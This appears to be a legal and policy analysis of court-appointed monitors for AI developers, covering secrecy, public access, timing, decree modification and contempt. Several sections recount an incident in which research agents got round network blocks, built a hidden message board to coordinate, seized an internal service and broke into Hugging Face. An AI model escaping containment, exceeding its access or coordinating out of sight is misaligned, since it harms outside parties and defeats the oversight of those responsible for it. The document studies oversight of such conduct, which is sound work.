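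Vetting the monitor's staff reduces the risk of a leak from inside, but government security clearances are of limited use for this. They give access to classified information, and most of a developer's secrets aren't classified. Only the executive branch can grant clearances, generally to U.S. citizens, so requiring them would exclude many AI engineers. A few staff might need clearances to review tests of what information a model can provide about nuclear weapons, because American law can treat weapon designs as classified even when a private person produces them. For everyone else, background checks and disclosure of financial ties would probably be enough.

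The monitor can also write separate reports for different readers, and the decree can limit how those readers use its findings.

### How the Microsoft judgment kept its committee quiet

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2002) required the technical committee's members, staff and consultants to sign confidentiality agreements that let them share what they learned only with Microsoft, the plaintiffs or the court. Everything they gathered or wrote counted as "Highly Confidential" under the protective order in the case. No member could make a public statement about the committee's activities.

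The plaintiffs, too, could disclose Microsoft's information only to enforce the judgment, in a legal proceeding to which one of them was a party, or where the law required it. In a case that didn't involve Microsoft, they generally had to give the company ten days' notice before using material it had marked as protected.

The judgment also barred the plaintiffs from using the committee's findings, recommendations or working papers as evidence in an enforcement proceeding, and barred committee members from testifying before any tribunal about any matter related to the judgment. To prove a violation, the plaintiffs would have had to collect the evidence themselves, which they could do by inspecting source code and records, interviewing employees and demanding reports under oath.

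These terms probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to admit mistakes. But a state attorney general has few people who could reconstruct how an AI agent escaped, and a ban on using the monitor's findings would force the state to repeat the hardest part of the work. The Google judgment is a better model because it lets the plaintiffs use the committee's reports while protecting members from having to testify. A developer would object that it cannot cross-examine a written report. The monitor could partly answer this by attaching the logs and test results behind each finding, so the developer's experts could challenge the finding.

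A monitor may also have to keep secrets from the company it oversees. In May 2026 the judge in the Google case took up a dispute over the company's access to confidential information that third parties had given the committee, according to an order in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Similarly, a business that an AI agent had hacked might give a monitor details about its security that it didn't want the developer to know.

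### When the public can read a monitor's report

Journalists can ask the court for a monitor's reports even if the decree has confidentiality terms. The public has a right to see judicial records, which are roughly the documents that play a part in a judge's work.

Judge Brown (2013), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. American International Group*, explained why a report can fall outside that right even when a consent decree requires it. AIG, an insurance company, had agreed in 2004 to hire an independent consultant to examine its policies and past transactions. A reporter asked for the consultant's reports in 2011, and the trial judge ordered the release of redacted copies. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the order because the trial judge had not chosen or supervised the consultant, the reports had never been filed with the court, and no ruling had relied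 on them. AIG conceded that the reports might become judicial records if the court ever had to enforce the decree and their contents mattered.

The bank HSBC had a monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement it signed in 2012, after some $881 million in drug money passed through its American subsidiary. The trial judge, John Gleeson, insisted on supervising the agreement and ordered the government to file the monitor's report. The government warned that the report would be a road map for criminals looking for weaknesses in the bank's controls, but when a member of the public asked for it, Gleeson decided to release a redacted version.

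In *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), the Second Circuit kept the monitor's report sealed. It held that a judge has no general power to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement, so the report wasn't relevant to anything Gleeson had to decide, and filing it with the court did not make it relevant. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report* adds that one appeals judge, in a separate opinion, called on Congress to give courts such a power.

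An AI developer's lawyers would cite *HSBC*, but it would help them only a little, because a judge does supervise a consent decree. The Second Circuit distinguished two of its earlier cases partly because they involved that kind of supervision. In *United States v. Amodeo* (1995), an officer investigating union corruption under a consent decree filed a report with the court. The report was a judicial record, partly because it helped the judge check that the officer was doing her job. In *United States v. Erie County* (2014), a settlement over conditions in two county jails required compliance consultants to file their reports. Although the judge had not yet acted on the reports, the public had a right of access to them, because judges are accountable for inaction as well as action.

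How much the public learns could therefore depend on a decree's reporting arrangements. Reports that went only to an attorney general and stayed out of the court's files would resemble the AIG reports, although a court would have appointed the monitor who wrote them. Regular reports to the judge would resemble those in *Erie County*.

Secrecy is hardest to justify when a party files a report to obtain a ruling. If an attorney general attaches the report to a motion for contempt, the judge has to weigh it, and nobody can tell whether the ruling was right without seeing the evidence. The Second Circuit noted that papers asking a court for relief become judicial documents as soon as a party files them. The judge could still black out the steps of an attack and release the rest. The developer could appeal an unsealing order immediately, since no later ruling could make the information secret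 again.

State courts don't have to follow these federal decisions, but California's sealing rules draw a similar line. They don't apply to records filed in disputes over the exchange of evidence, but do apply to evidence that a party submits to win most other rulings.

### Asking the government for its copy

Journalists can also ask the government for a monitor's report under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal agencies' records to the public with certain exemptions. The main example is Siemens, a German engineering company that pleaded guilty in 2008 to breaking accounting rules in an American anti-bribery law. Its plea agreement required a monitor, and the company hired Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister. In 2013 the nonprofit news organisation 100Reporters asked the Justice Department for records of his work. The department eventually released about 500 pages,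 many of them redacted, and withheld another 4,293 in full.

In *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2018), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read a sample of the documents himself and found that the department had withheld too much of Waigel's work plan for his third year. The plan mostly described his methods, topics and schedule, so the exemption for commercial information covered only a section on Siemens's business in particular countries. The exemption did cover most of that year's report, which described the company's operations and how it ran its compliance programme. Contreras also let the department withhold some material that it had used in making its own decisions about Siemens.

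Waigel's team had met more than 2,300 employees and other witnesses. The judge let those below executive rank stay anonymous because they might face harassment or retaliation, but he required the department to release the names of the executives and of the monitor's team.

The ruling came almost five years after the request. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* also made it easier for agencies to withhold confidential commercial information. The federal act doesn't apply to state attorneys general, who have to follow their own states' public records laws. If a monitor sent the same report to ten states, the most open of the ten laws would determine how much of it could stay secret.

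### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Waigel joined the case to oppose the release of his records. He argued that he had promised Siemens confidentiality and that breaking the promise would threaten future monitors' access, Courthouse News reported. The law firm Weil warned in a client alert, *DOJ Required to Produce to Media Organization Certain Information Related to Siemens*, that the court had upended companies' longstanding presumption that whatever they gave a monitor would stay confidential.

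The concern is reasonable at an AI developer too. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is weak will speak more freely if the comment won't appear in a newspaper, and managers who expect publication may stop putting their doubts in writing.

But secrecy also protects careless monitors and attorneys general who ignore monitors' findings. Reisinger wanted to judge how well AIG's consultant, James Cole, and the agency that had sued the company had done their jobs. She pointed out that Cole had gone on to become U.S. deputy attorney general. Without his reports, the public had little way to tell how thorough he had been. If the public heard only that an AI developer was "in compliance", it would have to trust the monitor without being able to check, as it now has to trust the developer.

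Secrecy is easy to defend for witnesses, weights and methods of attack, but much harder for the monitor's conclusions and its own work. Even the *HSBC* decision repeats the sealed report's main criticisms, including that the bank's progress had been too slow in places and that senior managers in one business line had failed to cooperate properly with internal reviews. An AI monitor could likewise publish its conclusions, along with how many tests it repeated, how many employees it interviewed, and which records the developer refused to provide.

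The choice of monitor can also be public. In another case, Contreras ordered the Justice Department to name the people nominated as monitors in foreign bribery cases and to release records of the selection process, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

### Private lawsuits

An AI developer would worry about private plaintiffs at least as much as about journalists. A company hacked by an AI agent, or a family suing over ChatGPT, could demand the developer's copy of a report during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant evidence. Such plaintiffs would not have to rely on the public's right of access.

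Courts have ordered companies to give confidential reports and user data to the people suing them. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a report by the security firm Mandiant to customers suing over a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged for the work. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers suing it for copyright infringement.

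A critical report by a neutral monitor could greatly help someone seeking damages, so the developer would have a reason to dispute every sentence. The decree could say that the reports serve only to enforce it, but a judge in another case might not feel bound by an agreement the private plaintiff never signed. A complete ban on using the reports would also be hard on victims who cannot investigate for themselves. A fair compromise would keep the monitor's opinions and interview notes out of private lawsuits but leave the developer's original logs available, since private plaintiffs could have asked for those even without a monitor.

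### The monitor as a target for theft

A foreign intelligence service that couldn't break into OpenAI might instead target a 30-person office that held descriptions of OpenAI's weaknesses. AI agents might do the same, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

The court's computers are another weak point. In January 2021, after an apparent breach of their electronic filing system, the federal courts began accepting highly sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device, and storing them on computers with no network connection.

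As a starting point, a monitor of an AI developer should hold no model weights, leave attack methods and users' conversations at the developer's office, and delete whatever it no longer needs. An outside firm should test the monitor's security, and the monitor should have to tell the judge and the developer about any breach at once.

If the evidence stays with the developer, however, the developer could alter it. To detect any changes, the monitor could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changed the file, the code would no longer match it. A thief who stole the code could not reconstruct the file from it.

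### One finding, three versions

Suppose that during a test of an unreleased model, a wrong network setting lets AI agents reach the internet and break into another company. The developer takes six days to tell the monitor. The attorney general asks the judge to rule that the developer has violated the decree. The monitor writes a report for the judge and files it under seal. The lawyers for both sides also receive the report, because a judge should not rely on evidence that one side cannot answer.

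> On March 4, a test environment that paragraph 9 requires to be closed had an open route to the internet for 5 hours and 20 minutes. Agents used it to enter one outside company's systems and copy 212 files. An automatic alert went off after 11 minutes, but nobody read it until the test had ended. The developer notified the monitor on March 10, although paragraph 14 allows only 24 hours for notice. The developer accepts these facts, but argues that paragraph 9 covers only deliberate connections and that the 24 hours began when it finished its own inquiry. The network records and alert log are attached. The court may inspect a technical description of the route at the developer's office.

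The judge learns what is necessary to decide the dispute, including the developer's side of it. The attorney general needs to know more, since that office has to look for a pattern and decide whether to act again. Its confidential version contains the same facts and adds:

> The outside company is [name]. The developer informed it on March 9. The security team had missed a similar alert in November, and its manager had asked for more night staff in December. Two other test environments had the same wrong setting. The developer has repaired one and expects to repair the other by March 20. We recommend that it run no tests there until then. Your office may use this report to enforce the decree. Any other use requires the judge's permission.

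None of the versions describes the route in enough detail for someone to use it, quotes the developer's lawyers, or names the employees involved. The public version is the shortest:

> On March 4, AI agents escaped from a test environment at the developer, entered one outside company's computer systems and copied files. The developer has informed that company. The monitor checked the network records for the whole test and found no sign that the agents entered any other outside system. The developer reported the incident to the monitor after six days, but the decree allows only 24 hours. The developer denies that it violated the decree, and the judge will decide. The developer has closed the route the agents used, and related repairs are continuing. The monitor has left out details that could help someone repeat the attack. It will publish them by June 30 or explain why it cannot.

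Without the sentence about related repairs, the public version would be misleading, because it would mention only the route that the developer had closed and readers would assume the problem was over. The sentence also does not reveal to an attacker that another environment is still open.

A decree should give the developer narrower redaction powers than OpenAI had over METR's report. The developer could have five days to ask the monitor for deletions, with a specific reason for each, and the judge could settle any disputes. The public version would state how many deletions the developer requested and how many the monitor or the judge allowed.

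## Whether a monitor could keep up with development

Developers now release new models every few weeks, while the courts that set up monitors at Microsoft, Apple and Google needed weeks or months for each step. A monitor working at the courts' pace could easily deliver its warnings after the developer had acted.

### How often developers release models

Three American developers released seven models in ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon on November 10, 12 and 18, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. OpenAI made both models available to subscribers on four plans, according to a Japanese newsletter, FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). A monitor that started its review only at release would have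 been examining a product already in wide use.

An Indian newspaper article, Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counts 44 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and November 18. OpenAI released 14 of them, an average of one every 23 days, although it often released several together.

The gaps between a company's main models are longer, but they can still be shorter than a quarter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, dates GPT-5.2 to December 11, 2025, GPT-5.4 to March 5, 2026, and GPT-5.5 to April 23. Those gaps were twelve and seven weeks.

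Epoch also combines many test results into an index of overall capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The jumps between leaders have also become smaller, so a monitor wouldn't have to treat every new leader as a new danger. But a developer that expects to lead for only about seven weeks has a strong reason to resist any delay.

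### How quickly courts act

Apple's monitor arrived fastest. The judge appointed Michael Bromwich about six weeks after issuing her injunction in September 2013. Microsoft's committee took at least eleven weeks after the November 2002 judgment to find its third member. Google's committee could not start work until almost four months after the judgment in its case. The judge received the plaintiffs' first status report on May 4, 2026, about five months after that judgment.

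Disputes add more time. Apple's first objections to Bromwich took about three months to resolve, during which the monitorship stopped for about three weeks. The company's later attempt to remove him did not fail until May 2015.

The dispute over third parties' confidential information in the Google case reached Judge Mehta on May 1. Department of Justice court papers show that the two sides were still arguing about it on May 29. On June 23, apparently in the same dispute, Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that future disputes could be resolved "very quickly", as May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. The seven and a half weeks from May 1 to June 23 are longer than most models now stay at the top of Epoch's index.

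Routine reports are slow too. The interval between them ranges from three months for the Google committee to, typically, two years for assessors in Federal Trade Commission orders. A quarterly report on OpenAI covering mid-December 2025 to mid-March 2026 would have started with GPT-5.2 and ended with GPT-5.4.

In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, but someone has to present evidence and a clear request first. In a dispute about an AI model, gathering the evidence would probably take longer than getting a hearing.

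### The Hugging Face incident, from May to July

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of whether a monitor could keep up, because OpenAI missed several warnings over two months and the attack then developed within days.

The incident began with tasks that the agents could not complete. On May 8 an agent in a training run needed files from the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. The agent tried to get around the block and failed, according to OpenAI's technical report. On May 12 another agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the service gradually became a message board.

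By May 26 agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had been online. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents also probed their environment increasingly often, and the training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company established this only afterwards, by searching old records with improved detection tools.

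Agents took administrator control of the shared service on June 26. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills. They also found the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service and crashed it. OpenAI's responders found the break-in on July 5, took the service offline, and repaired the known weaknesses over two days. The people leading the response did not realise that the agents had been using a message board, or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

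By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. METR found that more than 50 joined within hours. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, which continued until July 13. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 it connected its agents to the attack, and on July 21 it told the public.

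The legal response took longer. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, about six weeks after the attack, and California sued in November.

### What three monitors would have known

Suppose OpenAI had already been under a decree that let a monitor see its incident records but not order it to stop a test. A quarterly monitor receives the records at the end of June and needs two weeks to review them. A monthly monitor receives them at the end of each month and needs one week. A resident monitor has an office at the company and can see security alerts at the same time as OpenAI's staff.

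| Date | Quarterly monitor | Monthly monitor | Resident monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26: a team sees agents using the message board and the internet | Knows nothing | Learns of it by June 7 if the team recorded it | Learns of it the same week if the team mentions it |
| June 27: staff let the test continue after an alert | Knows nothing | Learns of it by July 7 | Sees the alert and can recommend a pause |
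| July 5–7: OpenAI finds the break-in, makes repairs and restarts its tests | Knows nothing | Learns of the June alert as the tests restart | Sees the investigation and can object to the restart |
| July 11–13: agents attack Hugging Face | Is still reading June's records | Can ask about June's alert | Can raise the alarm if somebody is on duty |
| July 19–20: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Knows about June's alert | Has no July records until August | Sees the new alert and can help trace it |

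The quarterly monitor would have finished reading about June's alert on July 14, the day after the attack ended. It would not have reviewed the records of the attack until mid-October.

The monthly monitor would have had its best chance to intervene on June 7, almost three weeks before the agents took control of the shared service. It could have asked OpenAI to close the route to the internet and check whether other agents were using the message board. But the leaders of the July response did not understand what the team had seen in May, so a monthly summary would probably have left that out, and the monitor would have needed the team's original records.

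The resident monitor could have done the most between July 5 and July 7. If it had seen the message board in May or June, it could have told the response team and recommended keeping the tests offline until someone worked out how the agents were cooperating. But OpenAI's own employees, who were also on site and knew the systems better, decided in June to let the test run, and a monitor might have agreed with them. A monitor's main advantage is that it has no release date to meet, so it can more easily recommend a delay.

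A resident monitor that worked Monday to Friday would also have been off duty for all three alerts, which came on Saturday, June 27, and on two Sundays, July 5 and July 19. The attack began on a Saturday too, and the monitor would have returned on Monday, July 13, to find it nearly over.

### How courts change decrees

A six-year decree would outlast dozens of models, so both sides will probably want to change it. The leading federal case on changing decrees is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in 1979 to build a new jail with one inmate to a cell. The number of inmates grew faster than planned, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The trial judge refused, under an old test that allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong".

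The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test. A party that wants to change a decree must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and the change it proposes must fit the new circumstances. Changed facts can justify a modification if they make the decree much harder to follow, create unforeseen obstacles, or make enforcement harmful to the public. The Court then sent the case back to the trial judge, two and a half years after the sheriff's request.

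A party usually cannot get a decree changed because of events that it expected when it signed. Everyone who negotiates an AI decree in 2026 expects models to improve, so a developer could not escape a testing requirement just because its next model was better, and an attorney general could not easily add a requirement just because models had become more powerful. A party would have a stronger argument after an event that was a real surprise. OpenAI described the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so a party to an earlier decree could have argued that nobody had planned for it.

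*Horne v. Flores* (2009) concerns a defendant that solves the problem in a way the court did not order. A federal court had ruled in 2000 that Arizona was not doing enough for students learning English, and its later orders focused on funding. The state argued that it had improved these students' education by other means. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lower courts had focused too much on money and should have asked whether Arizona now complied with the underlying law. If the state had found a lasting solution, the orders should end.

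Much of *Horne* rests on respect for state governments' control over their own budgets and schools, which a private company cannot claim. But a developer could make a similar argument about its safeguards. If a decree required a person to approve each hacking test, and the developer later built a test network with no physical connection to the internet, the developer could ask the judge to drop the approval requirement. The monitor could test the new network and tell the judge whether it adequately replaced the approvals.

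In California state courts, a judge can modify a final injunction under section 3424 of the Civil Code if the facts or the law have materially changed, or if modifying it would serve the ends of justice. This standard is at least as flexible as the one in *Rufo*, but the party that wants the change still has to file a motion, present evidence and wait for a ruling.

### Why names, tests and thresholds go out of date

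A decree that named particular models would soon be out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within about two and a half months. Google stopped using the Pro and Flash names with its Gemini 4 models, so a requirement covering "every Gemini Pro model" might not have applied to them. A list of public products would also have left out the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

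Required tests can cause a different problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI switched the test off on July 20. If a decree had required OpenAI to run ExploitGym on every new model, the company would have had to either violate the decree or continue a test it had good reason to stop.

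A threshold stops distinguishing between models once every new model crosses it. FORSMILE reports that on OpenAI's own test of drug chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5%. OpenAI released them about four months apart. A decree requiring extra safeguards above 70% would have singled out the strongest model at first, but could soon apply to ordinary models too. The parties would then need a harder test to decide which models deserved the most attention.

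### Why a developer's own framework is a weak standard

A decree could avoid naming tests and thresholds by requiring the developer to follow its current safety framework. The developer could keep the framework up to date by revising it, but could also revise it to make its duties easier.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compares two of the company's safety policies. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, covers models used inside the company and requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of certain dangerous abilities. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and Europe. The group calls it a weaker version of the older policy. The newer framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, and says only that the company "may solicit and obtain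 input" from outsiders. If a decree referred to OpenAI's "safety framework" without specifying which one, the company could choose the one that is easier to meet.

The older policy had also become outdated. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, although the policy calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for critical abilities before any model reached that level, but it rated Astra's hacking abilities as critical without having done so. In August, it announced new safeguards and said it would update the policy and slow some of its training in the meantime. The group is a critic of OpenAI, but the dates and wording it cites are easy to check.

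A better decree would attach a dated copy of the framework and treat it as a minimum. The developer could make it stricter at any time, but would need the plaintiffs' or the judge's approval to weaken it. Copying the requirements into the order would also help in federal court, where Rule 65 says an injunction must describe what it requires rather than refer to another document. However, the developer would have less reason to try strict new policies, because it could not easily withdraw one that turned out badly. A six-month trial period for new commitments would reduce that problem.

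### Updating a decree without a new ruling

The parties can keep the lasting duties in the main text of a decree and put the technical details in a schedule. The main text might require the developer to contain its agents during dangerous tests. The schedule would list the current tests, thresholds and network controls. An updating clause would let the parties amend the schedule in writing after hearing from the monitor. If they could not agree within 14 days, the old version would stay in force while the judge decided.

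The Google judgment has a similar process. Its technical committee recommends how to interpret some of the requirements, and Google can "object and be heard by the Court", according to Department of Justice papers. The dispute that began in May arose from this process because the committee's recommendations could rely on confidential information that Google had not seen. An AI decree should specify what evidence the developer may see before it responds to a proposed update.

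The clause should require the consent of both parties. If the monitor could change the schedule alone, it would be creating obligations as well as checking compliance, and a court might reject the arrangement for the reasons that troubled the judges in *Microsoft* and *Cobell*. The parties should also file each new version with the court. Otherwise the developer could argue that an exchange of emails was not a clear enough order to support contempt, and the public would not know if the parties had agreed to weaken the decree.

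### What faster oversight would cost

Advance notice gives the monitor time to prepare. A decree could require 30 days' notice of major training runs and 14 days' notice of releases, with a short description of the planned tests and safeguards. It should also require notice of dangerous tests, including tests of research models. A monitor with the test plan could have learned that OpenAI's automated checks of the agents' reasoning would not run during the hacking tests, a gap the company later acknowledged. But developers change their training plans often, and a list of future models would be very valuable to a competitor. The monitor would also have to decide which notices mattered, because it could not examine 14 models equally closely in eleven months.

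A review window gives the monitor a fixed time to object before a release. Five working days would be enough to check whether the developer had completed the required tests, but not to repeat most of them. If the monitor didn't object in that time, the developer could go ahead with the release, so a slow monitor could not block a product indefinitely. A week is still a significant delay when the median lead lasts seven weeks. The developer could lose less time by sharing results as its tests finished and using the window for final checks.

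Safety fixes should not have to wait for a monitor's approval. In July OpenAI removed exposed credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about within two days. If it had needed approval five working days in advance, the agents would have had another week to use them. A decree could let the developer remove access or add restrictions immediately and tell the monitor afterwards. This exception should not cover an update that also gives the model new abilities, or restarting a test after the repair.

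If agents reached the internet without permission, for example, an automatic hold would require the developer to stop that test and not restart it until the monitor confirmed that the route was closed or 72 hours passed without an objection. A hold after the July break-in could have delayed the restart, and its main value would have been the extra time to discover the message board. It would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the agents later used a weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

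Holds also leave expensive computers idle and can interrupt tests that would have revealed a danger. Staff who know that an alert will stop their work may make the alarm less sensitive. The developer needs a reliable way to stop everything the hold covers. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack by July 23, but it later found another version still in light use and shut that down on July 29.

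Fast incident reports would help only if the duty to report began early enough. OpenAI told the public about the attack one day after linking the attack to its own agents, so a 24-hour deadline starting when the company recognised an attack on an outsider would have changed very little. A duty to report any unauthorised internet access within 24 hours could have brought the monitor in during May. But the monitor would then receive many reports of harmless mistakes, and responders would have to write them while trying to contain a problem. A first report of a few lines, with a fuller account three days later, would limit the burden.

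A permanent office at the developer would make all of these arrangements faster. The monitor would need about five engineers to keep one on duty for all 168 hours of the week. At $600,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, about a seventh of the estimated $22 million budget for a 30-person team. Sending copies of serious alerts to an on-call engineer's phone would be cheaper, but the engineer might not understand them without a colleague in the building. People who work beside the developer's staff for years can become reluctant to criticise them, so the monitor should rotate its resident engineers, even though each replacement would need several weeks to learn the systems.

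## What happens when the monitor objects

A monitor who spots a problem in time still has to get the developer to act on it. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday the monitor concludes that the developer stopped its hacking tests too early, so the model's low score doesn't show that it lacks dangerous abilities. The developer disagrees. The decree determines what the monitor can do next.

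### From advice to a veto

The table lists six possible powers, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Power | What the decree must contain | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the developer | Access to the people making the decision before they make it | The public, if the developer ignores good advice |
| Report to the plaintiffs and the judge | Recipients, deadlines and a right to send urgent reports | The developer, if a false alarm damages its reputation; the public, if nobody acts on a true one |
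| Demand an answer | A short deadline and a senior executive who must sign the reply | The developer, which loses a few hours of staff time |
| Refer the dispute to the judge | A right to file without the plaintiffs' permission, and a fast hearing | The public, because the developer can release the model while the judge decides |
| Hold the release until the judge rules | Permitted grounds, an expiry date and an exception for safety fixes | The developer and its customers, if the objection is wrong |
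| Veto the release | A standard for approval, a deadline and an appeal to the judge | The developer and its customers, if the monitor wrongly refuses; the public, if it wrongly approves |

Of the six powers, demanding an answer probably does the most good relative to the burden on the developer. It takes the developer little work and makes one person responsible for the decision. When OpenAI's responders advised in June 2026 that a hacking test could continue after a security alert, a monitor with this power could have asked a senior executive to explain why. An executive who has to sign the explanation may ask more questions first, and a judge can read it later if something goes wrong.

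If the monitor has a right to go directly to the judge, it can still raise objections when the plaintiff has lost interest. Google's committee has no such right, and police reform shows why it could matter. Christy Lopez, a former Justice Department lawyer who worked on police decrees, told Type Investigations (*One City's Struggle to Police the Police*, 2019) that lawyers on these cases have to push people hard. She said the department's lawyers knew they could not do so under the Trump administration, because they needed approval from above. Similarly, an attorney general who sued OpenAI in 2026 could lose the 2030 election to someone less interested in the case. To avoid becoming a party to the case, the monitor could file a short notice of the dispute and leave the arguments to the two sides.

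A hold prevents a developer from releasing its model while the lawyers argue, so delay no longer favors the developer. But the developer has to wait even if the monitor's objection is weak. Federal courts often make a plaintiff who wants a temporary order put up money to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, but a monitor has no money of its own and usually cannot be sued for its official work. A decree could instead limit the number of holds, for example by requiring the judge's permission for more than two a year.

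Holds make most sense for decisions that nobody can reverse. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, or undo a break-in by an agent that escaped during a test. It can, however, withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although people may already have misused it.

Giving the monitor a veto would go further. Florida has asked for something close to that, and OpenAI's own safety committee can already delay a release. But an outsider who approves a model shares responsibility for it, and may later be reluctant to report its problems. The developer could also use the approval as a defence. A hold followed by a quick hearing would provide most of the protection of a veto and leave the final decision to a judge.

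### How contempt works

A developer that released its model during a hold would risk contempt. The plaintiff would file a motion identifying the paragraph of the order it says the developer violated and the conduct that violated it, and the developer would have a chance to respond. In federal court, the plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the developer disobeyed a clear order. The developer can argue that compliance was impossible, or that it took every reasonable step and complied in substance. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court said that civil contempt is inappropriate when there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the conduct was wrongful.

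Federal Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. Courts generally apply the rule to consent decrees too. State courts also expect fair notice. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a public nuisance case about a San Jose street gang, California's supreme court considered whether the order told gang members clearly enough what they could not do.

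These requirements are easier to meet when the terms are simple. A court could need weeks of expert testimony to decide whether a model was safe to release, but anyone can check whether the developer released it before the hold expired.

Civil contempt works best on a violation that is still happening. A judge could fine a developer $1 million for each day it continued a forbidden training run, and the developer could end the fines by stopping. If an AI agent escaped and returned within five hours, the developer would have no ongoing violation to stop. The judge could still order the developer to compensate the plaintiff for its losses, but a state plaintiff might have few losses of its own.

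A large fine for past conduct can count as criminal punishment. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had announced a schedule of fines for violating an order that restricted a union's conduct during a strike, then imposed more than $64 million in fines. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the $52 million still in dispute was criminal, so the union was entitled to a jury trial and proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

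California's penalties are small. The Code of Civil Procedure generally limits the punishment for a contempt to a $1,000 fine and five days in jail. Section 17207 of the Business and Professions Code adds a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an unfair competition injunction and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. At that rate, a 30-day violation would cost $180,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI.

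The parties can solve this problem by agreeing on penalties in the decree, as they often do in environmental cases. A developer might accept a $5 million penalty for breaking a hold and another $1 million for each day the model stayed available. The amounts would need a reasonable relationship to the expected harm, because a court might refuse to enforce arbitrary penalties.

### Three sample clauses

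"Maintain reasonable safeguards" is the broadest of three clauses that a plaintiff might propose. It would cover dangers that nobody thought of when they wrote the decree, including a message board that agents built for themselves. But it would be very hard to enforce, because the developer could find an expert to call almost any safeguard reasonable, which would create enough doubt to prevent a finding of contempt. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order of this type because its demand for a reasonable data security programme was too vague to enforce. The monitor could still base questions and advice on the clause, as long as the decree doesn't rely on it for punishment.

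An order to follow a published framework is easier to enforce if the parties copy a dated version into the decree, but enforcement still depends on how the developer worded the framework. A court can hold the developer in contempt for breaking a commitment that it "will" test every model before release, but not for ignoring a statement that it "may" consult outsiders. The framework might also require the developer to stop when a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability, but leave the developer to decide whether the model has reached it. A developer that never made that finding would never break the rule. To prevent this, the decree would have to replace the developer's judgment with something observable, such as a score on a named test or a successful attack on a practice network.

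The third clause, "do not resume a run until named conditions are met", is the easiest to enforce. A full version might read:

> If an agent reaches the internet without permission, the developer must stop the training run that produced it. The developer must not resume that run, or start another from any saved version of the same model, until it has (a) closed the route and shown that repeating the agent's steps no longer works, (b) replaced every password and key the agent could read, and (c) given the monitor the complete activity logs at least 72 hours in advance.

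A judge could check each condition against the records. The wording on saved versions prevents the developer from restarting the same work under a different name. The clause's weakness is that its drafters have to choose the right conditions. OpenAI could have met conditions (a) and (b) in July 2026 without noticing its agents' message board.

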